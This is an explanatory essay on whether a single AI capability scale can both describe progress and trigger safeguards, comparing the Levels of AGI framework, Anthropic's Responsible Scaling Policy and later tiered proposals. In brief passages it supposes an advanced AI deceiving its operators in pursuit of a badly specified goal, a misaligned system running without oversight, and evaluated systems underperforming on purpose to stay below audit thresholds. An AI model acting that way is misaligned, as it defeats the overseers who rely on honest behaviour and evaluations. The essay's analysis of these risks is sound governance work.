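# Can one AI scale both describe progress and trigger safeguards?

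## What a descriptive scale does and what a safeguard trigger does

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use levels for two purposes. Some levels describe how capable an AI system is. Others determine when a developer has to add protections, such as tighter security or filters on what users can get the system to produce. Both kinds usually form a numbered scale and rely on tests of what a system can do, so one scale might serve both purposes. Part of the appeal of a single scale is that a legislator or a journalist can follow one number much more easily than a separate threshold for each danger.

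### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines capabilities as what a system can do and how well it does it, under specific conditions. In a study cited in the report, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture, so a model's measured ability to answer questions about daily life depends on which country the questions cover. General capability means performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks rather than in one domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the far end of general capability, a hypothetical system that matches or beats people at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks.

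Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a safeguard is a measure that protects against such harm. Capability affects risk but doesn't determine it. A model that could coach someone through making a nerve agent is as capable on a locked server as on a public website, and a filter that blocks those answers lowers the risk without changing the underlying skill. Some of the danger exists before deployment, the point at which a developer opens a system to users. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, distinguished deployment risks, which come from active use, from containment risks, which come from merely having the model, since it might be stolen or escape during internal work.

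Autonomy is the most ambiguous of these words, because people use it for both an ability and a permission. Capability autonomy is how much a system can do without human help. Permitted autonomy is how much its operator lets it do without human approval in a given deployment. An AI agent that could run a firm's accounts unaided for a week may still have to ask before each payment. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, that people might build an AGI and decide not to deploy it autonomously, or decide differently for different settings. They compare this to self-driving cars, noting that even when full automation is widely available, learners will still need cars they drive themselves.

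### Describing and requiring

A descriptive scale is an ordered set of levels for reporting what AI systems can do, so that people can compare systems and talk about progress. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, on levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and grade narrow systems separately from general ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) extends that work by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that without firmer measurement, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to govern well. A wrong grade can mislead many people, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to act.

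A safeguard trigger is a stated condition that obliges someone to add protections once a system meets it, or once the developer cannot rule out that the system meets it. A capability threshold is a trigger defined by something the model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic explained the need for such conditions by imagining a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a rocket boost. Manufacturers would want to check for this often and know beforehand what they would do if they found it.

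Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is a clear example of a safeguard trigger, though the company has since rewritten it. A capability threshold determined when protections had to increase, and a matching set of "required safeguards" determined by how much. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of security and deployment measures that get stricter at each level. Such policies have spread, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from a research organisation, dates Anthropic's substantial rewrite to 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, puts its notes on ASLs in an appendix.

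Triggers also depend on things other than the model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured risk against a baseline of tools such as search engines and textbooks. It said that a model that first merited ASL-3 protections might later drop to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere. The model's abilities would not have changed, so on a descriptive scale such a drop would be an error, or at least a sign that the test had changed.

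The two traditions, in the forms debated today, appeared within weeks of each other. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Morris and colleagues released their paper that November, describing AI systems as of September and referring to the policy as concurrent work. Anthropic (2023) based its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which specify how laboratories must handle dangerous biological materials. Morris and colleagues drew on the auto industry's levels of driving automation, which had given people a shared vocabulary for talking about self-driving cars.

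### An uneven model

Suppose a developer tests a new model on twenty cognitive tasks. On nineteen, it performs at the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. On the twentieth, guiding a person with an undergraduate science degree through making and releasing a biological weapon, it does better than 99% of specialists. Two other hypothetical models help show what is odd about this one. Neither has any ability on the weapons task, and they differ from each other only in how well they do the other nineteen.

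| Invented model | Nineteen ordinary tasks (percentile) | Weapons task (percentile) | Average of all twenty | Weapons safeguards needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 50 | 99 | 52.5 | Yes |
| Harmless twin | 50 | 0 | 47.5 | No |
| Strong but harmless | 90 | 0 | 85.5 | No |

If the cut-off on the average of percentiles is low enough to catch the uneven model, it also catches the strong but harmless one, which does not need these particular safeguards. A higher cut-off misses the uneven model, the only one that does need them. The twin's overall figure is only five points from the uneven model's, although the two need completely different handling. The average is a crude statistic, but its crudeness does not cause these difficulties.

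Morris and colleagues rate a system by the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, and allow that it may do much better on a few, so the uneven model and its twin would both count as "Competent". "Average" is a high bar in this scheme because each task's comparison group is people who already have the skill, and no public system had reached Competent AGI when they wrote. They also recommend that developers set out the mixture of performance levels in model cards, the documents published alongside their models. A descriptive report on the uneven model should therefore give its general level and plainly state the exception, because the word "Competent" alone omits the fact that matters most for safety.

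A trigger should yield a much narrower report. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the question would be whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it could, the ASL-3 deployment and security standards would apply, whatever the other nineteen scores were. Even the score of 99 would be only part of the evidence. Anthropic framed this threshold as a comparison between what would-be attackers, given funding and up to a year, could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. A percentile for the model alone does not measure what people can do with it.

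Existing chess programs also rank differently on the two kinds of scale. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue as Virtuoso Narrow AI and Stockfish as Superhuman Narrow AI, the top two levels of their performance scale. In 2023, Anthropic gave an AI system trained only to play chess as an example of ASL-1, the level with no required measures. Both classifications are correct, because a program can beat every human at chess without endangering anyone.

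Chess engines are narrow by design, though, and the uneven model is a thought experiment, so neither shows how often a general-purpose system will be much more dangerous than its overall level suggests. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current systems "jagged", strong on hard benchmarks and weak on some basic tasks, and conclude that they are hard to capture with a single metric. Jaggedness does not establish that the dangerous skills are the unusually strong ones. If weapons knowledge, hacking skill and ordinary competence mostly rise together, a general level might still be a tolerable proxy for the specific danger, and no developer would ever build the strong but harmless model in the table.

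### Three meanings of "one scale"

People who want a single scale may have any of three arrangements in mind.

Under *shared levels*, any system that reaches a given level must have that level's protections. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy worked this way. One table gave each ASL a description of dangerous capabilities, the measures required to store a model with them, and the measures required to deploy it. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" referred primarily to the safety measures, but that it was convenient to call a model "an ASL-3 model" when its abilities merited those measures. The ASLs graded dangerous abilities, not general capability, so extending the arrangement to a general scale would take a bolder rule, such as requiring ASL-3 security for any Competent AGI.

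Under a *fixed table*, two scales keep their own definitions, and a published conversion matches each general level to a set of safeguards. Morris and colleagues came close to this when they suggested adding test items matched to ASL capabilities to an AGI benchmark, to connect points on their scale to particular risks and mitigations. A table is more flexible than shared levels because each scale's descriptions can change without changing the other's. It still depends on the assumption that systems at the same general level need the same protection, and the uneven model and its twin are counterexamples.

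*Shared measurement* is the least demanding arrangement. People set two sets of cut-offs on a single test or quantity, one for describing progress and the other for requiring action. One such quantity is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human professional would need. Bengio and colleagues chart it to show how agents have improved. Anthropic used a similar measure as a checkpoint in its 2025 policy. Once a model could autonomously perform a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours, the company would aim to have the ASL-3 security standard in place or nearly so, publish an update on its progress, and begin testing for the full threshold on automated AI research. A model that manages four-hour tasks would therefore be higher on the chart than one that manages one-hour tasks, and would also have given Anthropic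 a reason to start this work.

Anthropic also used general measurements to decide which models needed a full assessment. It checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met that definition if it showed a fourfold gain in effective compute (better performance converted into the equivalent amount of extra training computation) on tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months' worth of improved techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated. This preliminary check is a screen, which selects models for closer testing but doesn't itself require safeguards. Someone can consistently object to a general score as a trigger for safeguards but accept it as a screen.

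The distinctions matter because an argument against one arrangement may not apply to another. The uneven model is a reason to reject shared levels and a fixed table when the levels measure general capability. It is not a reason to reject shared measurement, provided that the weapons task is among the tests, because the developer can run all twenty, publish the whole profile, and act on the one score. Evidence that ordinary testing understates what a determined attacker could get out of a model would be a reason to doubt shared measurement, since a test run that is good enough for ranking models might be far too weak for deciding that one of them is safe to release.

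### The claims to test

The case against a single scale is that describing progress and triggering safeguards need separate definitions, separate standards of evidence and separate owners. These are three claims, and one could be true even if the others are false.

The uneven model illustrates the claim that descriptions and triggers need different definitions. A useful description covers the range of what a system can do, while a useful trigger covers only a particular ability, the person who might misuse it and the harm that could follow. Defenders of a common definition can reply that a sufficiently detailed description, listing dangerous skills alongside ordinary ones, would contain everything a trigger needs.

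Descriptive scales and safeguard triggers handle missing evidence differently. A descriptive scale normally credits a system with an ability after someone demonstrates it. A trigger may require a rule-out, in which the developer shows that the model lacks the ability. This takes serious elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out the model's best performance. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A descriptive scale that used the same rule would credit systems with many abilities that no one had observed.

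The owner of a scale is the body that defines the levels, assigns systems to them and may revise them. Developers currently own most descriptive scales and most safeguard triggers. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether a model fell short of a threshold, and the company's board had to approve changes to the policy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of competing approaches to defining AGI, reports that benchmark selection, certification and future revision of the Levels of AGI remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. A body that publishes a measure of progress has ordinary reasons to adjust it as the field moves. The claim to test is that it should not be able to change anyone's safety obligations by doing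 so.

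## What the Levels of AGI paper says about risk and deployment

Morris and colleagues wanted their levels to measure progress, but also hoped they would help people think about danger. They begin by saying that shared definitions of AGI would support risk assessments, mitigation strategies and clear criteria from regulators, among other things, and they give a full section to risk, autonomy and deployment. Their framework is therefore a good test of how useful a descriptive scale can be for safety.

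### The levels

The framework grades performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill.

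| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
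| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Not yet achieved |

"Levels of AGI" called Level 4 "Virtuoso" until its September 2025 revision, so older accounts describe Deep Blue as Virtuoso Narrow AI. The revision kept the classifications from September 2023, so its "not yet achieved" labels can't be used to judge systems from 2026.

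"Levels of AGI" defines a general system's level as its minimum performance on most tasks, so it rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging. The chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues did not decide what share of tasks counts as "most". They expected a very high percentage, probably below 100, and called the exact share an open research question. They didn't propose a benchmark either, so there is no fixed procedure yet for assigning a level to a general system.

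### Potential, and a path

Two of the paper's six principles for defining AGI bear directly on safeguards. One of them, "potential, not deployment", bases a system's level on its demonstrated ability to do the tasks, whether or not anyone has released it. Morris and colleagues reasoned that requiring deployment would introduce legal and social obstacles, along with ethical and safety concerns. A developer might have to release a possibly dangerous system to find out its level.

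Measuring potential is also useful for a safeguard trigger. Protections need to be ready before release, and someone who steals a model can ignore any restrictions its developer built into the product. Potential is therefore the right thing to measure for risks that come from merely having a model.

Another principle, ecological validity, supports the opposite approach. It calls for test tasks that resemble things people value in the real world, and "Levels of AGI" adds that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance rather than idealised performance. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert, for example, but suggests it may be only Competent in practice, because most people can't write prompts well enough to get its best work. Skilled prompt writers sell their prompts online. The lower rating is probably the better guide to how useful the product is to the public, but the higher one is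 the better guide to the risk from attackers, since they can buy prompts too.

The other relevant principle in "Levels of AGI" is to define a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues intended each level to come with benchmarks, identified risks and changes in how people work with AI. This would link levels to risks, and someone else could then complete a fixed table by linking those risks to safeguards.

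### Risks that rise and fall

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues expect the risks below Expert AGI, and from narrow systems at any level, to come mostly from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI they expect structural risks, such as mass job losses as AI becomes able to replace people in one industry after another. They expect most of the extreme risks, including threats to humanity's existence, to arise at Exceptional AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), their term for a Superhuman general system. For example, an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

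*Levels of AGI* says that reaching Expert AGI probably reduces the risk of incorrect task execution, because an Expert system should make fewer mistakes than an Emerging or Competent one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to avoid severe harm, also lists better capabilities as a protection against AI mistakes. Its other three protections are keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking the safety of its actions, and releasing systems in stages. All three are choices about deployment. A system's accuracy may lead an operator to trust it with more important work, such as running the power grid, which can easily undo the benefit of its making fewer mistakes.

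A scale can accommodate risks that rise and fall if each level has its own list of risks. Problems arise when people treat the level number as a measure of danger. For example, a rule that adds duties at each level and never removes any would require an Expert AGI to undergo every error check written for an Emerging one. That might be sensible caution, but it wouldn't follow from the paper's account of the risks.

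Even a direct measure of risk can hide this kind of change. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, describes a metric that multiplies the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity of the violations. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. If an older agent breaks a constraint in 8% of its tasks, always with low severity, and a newer one does so in 2%, always with high severity, both score 0.02. The older agent mostly needs routine error checking, while the newer one may need a person to approve its most consequential actions.

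The narrow column is a harder case. Morris and colleagues expect human actions to be the main source of risk from both Siri at Level 2 and AlphaFold at Level 5. Their assessment covers who is likely to cause harm, but not how bad the harm could be. A system equally superhuman at designing pathogens would also be Level 5 Narrow AI.

The Levels of AGI paper also warns that if AI moves between levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can adapt, international relations could become unstable, and the first country to reach ASI might gain a large military advantage. A level does not record this speed, because it is the same whether the field took ten years or six months to reach it. The paper acknowledges that policymakers need a more complete analysis of the risks at each level.

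### What capability unlocks

Morris and colleagues say that capabilities are prerequisites for risk, and that the interface, the task, the scenario and the user also substantially affect it. They grade one part of this context, the division of work between the person and the AI, on a separate scale of six autonomy levels, which roughly describe how much the AI is permitted to do on its own.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | AGI levels that unlock it | Example risks |
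|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The human does everything | None needed | Those that already exist |
| 1, Tool | The human controls the task and the AI automates routine parts | Possible: Emerging Narrow. Likely: Competent Narrow | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2, Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Possible: Competent Narrow. Likely: Expert Narrow, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
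| 3, Collaborator | The human and the AI work as equals | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow, Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid societal change |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads and the human gives guidance or does subtasks | Possible: Exceptional Narrow. Likely: Expert AGI | Mass labour displacement, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Likely: Exceptional AGI, ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

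The Levels of AGI paper uses "unlock" to forecast when people could possibly, or would probably, deploy and adopt an autonomy level successfully. Unlocking a level isn't a safety clearance, and the paper stresses that the right autonomy level need not be the highest one available. Nor does the table stop anyone from giving an Emerging AGI full autonomy. It only implies that the attempt would probably go badly. Lassiter and Bent lose this distinction when they summarise the paper as suggesting that higher levels of autonomy "are achieved" as AGI capabilities progress.

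The forecasts also depend on how uneven general systems are. The Consultant role is likely with either an Expert Narrow AI or an Emerging AGI, because an Emerging AGI may already perform at the Competent or even Expert level on some tasks. People can therefore sensibly delegate more to it on those tasks than its overall level suggests.

The table's example risks don't include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They are only examples, but those two omissions matter a lot for safeguards. A chatbot that coaches a novice through making a weapon is only a Consultant (autonomy Level 2), because it acts when someone asks it to. The most severe misuse could therefore occur at Level 2, while the table adds ennui as a risk at Level 4. Severity doesn't reliably rise with either autonomy level or AGI level.

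Level 5 has another problem. Morris and colleagues say their definition of a fully autonomous AI implicitly assumes that it is aligned, meaning that it can act as people intend without continuous oversight, and that it knows when to consult humans. Yet they also list misalignment as a risk at that level. This most naturally means that the definition describes the system people think they are deploying, and the risk is that they are wrong. A trigger would have to apply in that case, when a misaligned system is running without oversight.

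### Can a scale that excludes deployment carry deployment risk?

The AGI level alone can't both describe progress and trigger safeguards, because it doesn't reflect how a model is used. If one copy of a model drafts emails for a person to approve and another sends payments unattended, both have the same AGI level, but anyone deciding on safeguards needs to tell them apart. The autonomy level distinguishes the two uses, but it leaves out other things that Morris and colleagues say affect risk, such as the task and the user.

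Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, fill part of this gap by grading agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect its environment). They give the same autonomy grade, A.3, to the Go program AlphaGo and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use. AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy because it can change only a simulated game, while Claude gets E.3 because it can operate a computer. AlphaGo could play unsupervised for years without hurting anyone, so its autonomy grade alone doesn't justify safeguards.

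An agent's efficacy depends heavily on its environment and tools, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model may have very different profiles in different settings. Any scale that captures deployment risk would therefore have to grade deployments as well as models. A developer could measure a model once before release, but someone, quite possibly a customer, would need to grade each new use.

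Morris and colleagues describe the autonomy and capability scales as correlated. Lassiter and Bent report that Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that designers can set autonomy independently of capability, so capability benchmarks can't measure it. Feng and colleagues instead grade the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. Both views can be right, because people may tend to give more capable systems more freedom even though nothing forces them to. A correlation is good enough for predicting how most people will use AI, but it is much weaker support for a safeguard rule, since the dangerous deployments may be the ones that depart from the usual pattern.

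### The proposed bridge to Anthropic's policy

The paper comes closest to combining the jobs of describing progress and triggering safeguards when it suggests that an AGI benchmark include test items matched to ASL capabilities. The two scales already had one point in common, since the leading chatbots of 2023 were both Emerging AGI and ASL-2.

Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains skills may matter for safety, for example if it gains strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. A benchmark with matched items would show this combination to anyone who read the full results, and it would let one round of testing inform both a progress report and a safety decision.

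The matched tasks would have little effect on the level, though. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, five of them matched to ASL-3 capabilities, and a system must pass 180 to be rated Competent. A system that passes 185 ordinary tasks and none of the matched ones is Competent. A second system that passes the same 185 and all five matched tasks is also Competent, although only the second needs the extra safeguards. A third system passes all five matched tasks but only 170 ordinary ones, so its total of 175 falls short of Competent, even though it may be as dangerous as the second.

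A rule could avoid this by requiring safeguards for any system that passes the matched items, whatever its total score, but then the AGI level would play no part in the decision. The bridge would connect levels to mitigations only if systems at a given level usually passed the same matched items. Including the items in a benchmark is one way to check this.

Publishing the test items also carries a risk. "Levels of AGI" favours testing for dangerous capabilities, partly because most of them have good uses as well as bad ones, and proposes running the tests in a sandbox. But it acknowledges that a public benchmark might help malicious actors optimise for the same capabilities, and it leaves that problem open. Keeping the items secret would reduce the danger, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever ran the test, which would undermine the purpose of a common language.

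Anthropic has also since separated its capability thresholds from its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and then rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. A benchmark tied to the 2023 descriptions would have needed repeated revision to keep matching the policy.

### A vocabulary without obligations

"Levels of AGI" is best read as offering a vocabulary for discussing risk without imposing duties on anyone, and most of the text supports this reading. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers document uneven performance and choose autonomy levels carefully, but no level requires a developer to add a protection or hold back a release. They claim that using the scales for capability and human-AI interaction together allows more nuanced risk assessments and deployment decisions than considering capability alone, though someone still has to make those assessments.

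Google DeepMind's later work fits this reading. Shah and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the Levels of AGI paper, limit their safety research to systems up to Exceptional AGI and leave novel risks from superintelligence for later. To decide when a model needs protection against misuse, they use the company's separate Frontier Safety Framework, under which developers test for particular dangerous capabilities and add security and deployment measures if they find them. The company therefore uses its AGI levels to set the scope of its safety research, but not to trigger safeguards. This is only one organisation's practice, but having created the levels, it had more reason than others to use them as triggers.

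Some of the risks would be hard to turn into duties for developers. The danger that the paper ties most clearly to Expert AGI is structural, and Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because they are much harder for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. A company can filter out weapons advice but has no comparable safeguard against mass unemployment, so if reaching Expert AGI triggered any duty, it would probably fall on governments.

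"Levels of AGI" was intended to support regulators' criteria, but its vocabulary creates no legal duties until legislators write it into law. At present, the paper would give them very little to enforce, because it has no benchmark or pass mark and its list of risks is incomplete.

### Criticisms of the framework

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the framework a valuable starting point but object that its matrix divides systems into narrow and general, although generality comes in degrees. They propose a scale from G.0, for no ability in any domain, to G.5, for the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A G.1 agent masters a single task and a G.2 agent a closely related set, such as board games, while G.3 covers several different domains and G.4 most domains. They want this detail because forecasts of an agent's likely impact depend on how general it is.

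The objection is right about the matrix, which has only two columns, narrow and general. A system with expert skill in biology, chemistry and medicine but no skill at anything else would presumably fall in the same cell as DALL-E 2. The objection is a little unfair to the thinking behind the matrix, though. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which is a matter of degree, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes the framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional.

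Finer grades of breadth would fix that, but they wouldn't solve the problem for safeguards. A G.2 agent might have mastered board games, or it might have mastered a closely related set of laboratory skills useful for making weapons. Both agents get the same grade because it measures only how broad the set of tasks is, while a safeguard trigger depends on which tasks are in it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* grades the Levels of AGI framework as a tool for settling public claims that a system has reached AGI. The framework scores high on generality and on being explicit about the role of autonomy. It gets only partial marks for testability, specifying the comparison group and stability over time, because it has no executable test and no fixed procedure for revising the levels. A single author assigned these marks, and no independent evaluator has repeated the scoring.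 The marks also don't transfer directly to safeguards, because a definition meant to trigger early protection can reasonably tolerate more false positives than a public verdict can, though the lack of an executable test would be a problem for either purpose.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects basing policy on AGI. It argues that decisions should depend on progress in highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, since an AI could be a national security concern but not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving physical tasks out of their requirements and replacing the single threshold with levels. The broader objection to basing policy on AGI still applies, because an AI could acquire any of the three abilities well before it reaches Competent AGI, or reach Competent AGI without them.

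## Proposals that attach duties to capability or autonomy levels

Morris and colleagues attached no duties to their levels, but several later proposals attach duties to a scale of capability or autonomy. The details of these proposals matter because a scale that seems sensible in general may still single out the wrong systems once it has specific cut-offs.

### The best case for one scale

Lawmakers and companies will struggle to agree on duties if they describe the same system in different terms. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, that organisations find it hard to reason consistently about oversight, acceptable risk and accountability for AI agents without clear, shared definitions of autonomy. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite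 the auto industry's levels of driving automation as evidence that a graded scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

The main objection is that a shared vocabulary only helps people write a rule clearly. Two regulators who agree on what "Competent" means may still disagree about whether Competent systems need extra security, or whether general competence is the right condition. Papers also define the same terms differently. *Levels of AGI* uses "Consultant" for an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it for a person whom the AI asks for advice while leading the work. A law about "consultant-level" agents would cover very different systems depending on which definition it used.

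A general trigger might also catch dangers that nobody thought to list. Policies like Anthropic's set thresholds for specific abilities, so a model that is dangerous in an unforeseen way may cross none of them. A rule covering every system above some general level would at least bring that model under scrutiny. This is probably the strongest argument for a single scale.

But a general level can't be used to decide which protections to add. A filter on weapons advice won't stop an agent from making bad payments, and a score of 80% is no reason to choose that filter over limits on payments. Some measures, such as delaying a release or locking down the model's files, work against unforeseen dangers. They are also expensive, and a general trigger would impose them on harmless systems too. A general trigger would be easier to defend if it served as a screen and required only closer testing.

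The remaining argument is that outsiders can check one public number more easily than a developer's private judgement about a dozen confidential tests. If the threshold is 75% and the model scored 78%, the developer has little room to argue that the rule doesn't apply. Reynolds (2025) gives the main objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*, a proposal for evaluating AGI: a single threshold shows developers exactly what to optimise. They can train on the kinds of question in the test, or add temporary aids that raise the score during testing. Reynolds still wants scores to carry duties, and tries to design a set of measurements that would be harder to game.

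### Tiers built on a general score

Reynolds starts from a test battery that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. It covers ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from patterns in test results. Reynolds objects that equal weights treat a slow system and a system with no lasting memory as equally deficient. He also objects to testing only once, because a model that scores 70% on reasoning today might score 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow.

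His alternative treats general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", a term from the philosophy of science for properties that occur together because mechanisms keep them together. Biological species are the standard example. Reproduction and shared ancestry keep members of a species similar, although the species may have blurry boundaries. On this account, a generally intelligent system needs a range of abilities and mechanisms that preserve them under stress.

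Reynolds therefore proposes two main numbers. One is a breadth score, the weighted average of the ten domain scores. He sets each weight with the formula *w = λg + (1 − λ)s*, where *g* reflects how closely the ability tracks general intelligence in people, *s* is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it, and *λ* is between 0.6 and 0.9. Evaluators would report the score for the whole range of *λ* to show how much the choice matters. In his example weights, reasoning gets 14%, long-term storage 7% and processing speed 6%. A complete lack of long-term storage would therefore lower the score by 7 points, compared with 10 under equal weights, even though missing memory was his main complaint.

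The other number does more to penalise forgetful systems. Reynolds calls it the Cluster Stability Index (CSI), and it combines three measures that each run from 0 to 1:

- *Profile stability* (*p*) is how well the pattern of strong and weak domains survives delays, reworded questions and the loss of tools.
- *Durable learning* (*d*) is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, in fresh sessions without tools.
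- *Error decay* (*e*) is how far the system reduces its mistakes over repeated attempts, with a penalty for getting worse along the way.

The index is the geometric mean of its three measures, *CSI = (p × d × e)^(1/3)*, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A system that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has an ordinary average of 0.67 but a CSI of about 0.55.

Reynolds then attaches duties to combinations of the two numbers.

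| Tier | Breadth score | Stability | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | CSI above 0.75 | Quarterly capability assessments, reports on training data and architecture |
| B | Above 75% | CSI above 0.85, and durable learning above 0.7 at 72 hours | Independent safety audits, external attempts to find flaws, publication of the results |
| C | Above 90% | CSI above 0.9, and all three measures above thresholds based on human performance | Deployment restrictions, alignment testing, assessment of effects on society |

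He calls these numbers illustrative and says regulators should set the real ones after seeing how scores are distributed across many models. His actual proposal is the structure, in which a system must meet every condition in a given row before the duties apply.

Reynolds gives the example of a system with a breadth score of 55% and a CSI of 0.91. It is stable enough for Tier C but five points short of the breadth required for Tier A, so it triggers nothing. He presents this as the right result because the system is dependable but not very general.

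For safeguards, it matters what makes up the 55%. Suppose the system can't process images or sound. Those two domains have 8% of the weight each in Reynolds's example, so the system needs to average about 65.5% on the other eight to reach 55%. If its developer adds vision and hearing at the same standard, the breadth score rises to 65.5% and Tier A applies, provided that stability holds up, even though the system may be no more dangerous than before. A system could also be first-rate at hacking and stay at 55%, because the battery has no domain for hacking.

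Another gap is that the framework, according to Reynolds, measures abilities at the level of a well-educated adult and doesn't cover deep expertise such as cutting-edge scientific research. That limit is reasonable for a test of generality, but it means the score may barely separate a model with a good student's knowledge of virology from one with a specialist's. A weapons threshold depends on a similar distinction.

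Because a system must meet every condition, the scale also has gaps at the top. Suppose a system has perfect scores in every domain except long-term storage, where it scores zero. With the example weights, its breadth score is 93%, above the cut-off for Tier C. But if it retains only 5% of what it learns between sessions and scores 0.95 on the other two stability measures, its CSI is about 0.36, so not even Tier A applies. This is an extreme case, but Reynolds wrote in 2025 that many models were at or near zero on retaining new information.

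He has a good reason for testing memory without tools, since he wants to know what the system can do by itself. If a system scores 90% with tools and 45% without them, he would credit it with 45%. But someone misusing the system would leave the tools on, so the 90% score is the better guide to the danger.

Reynolds's defences against gaming also assume that developers want high scores. He would have evaluators draw the specific tests at random from published families, so that developers couldn't train for them. But if audits start at 75%, a developer has a reason to score 74%, and random selection doesn't help against deliberate underperformance. Because every condition has to hold, a developer could stay below the threshold by falling short on just one, perhaps by leaving out long-term memory.

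The tiers make more sense for dangers that come from broad, dependable competence. An employer can't replace an office of people with a system that forgets its work overnight, so a high breadth score with high stability is a plausible warning of large job losses. Tier C's assessment of effects on society fits that danger well.

### Duties for the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

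In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence, and that companies should build powerful tools that remain under human control. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality and high intelligence. He thinks this combination is what makes people so effective and would allow digital systems to replace them wholesale, which he considers one of the main dangers.

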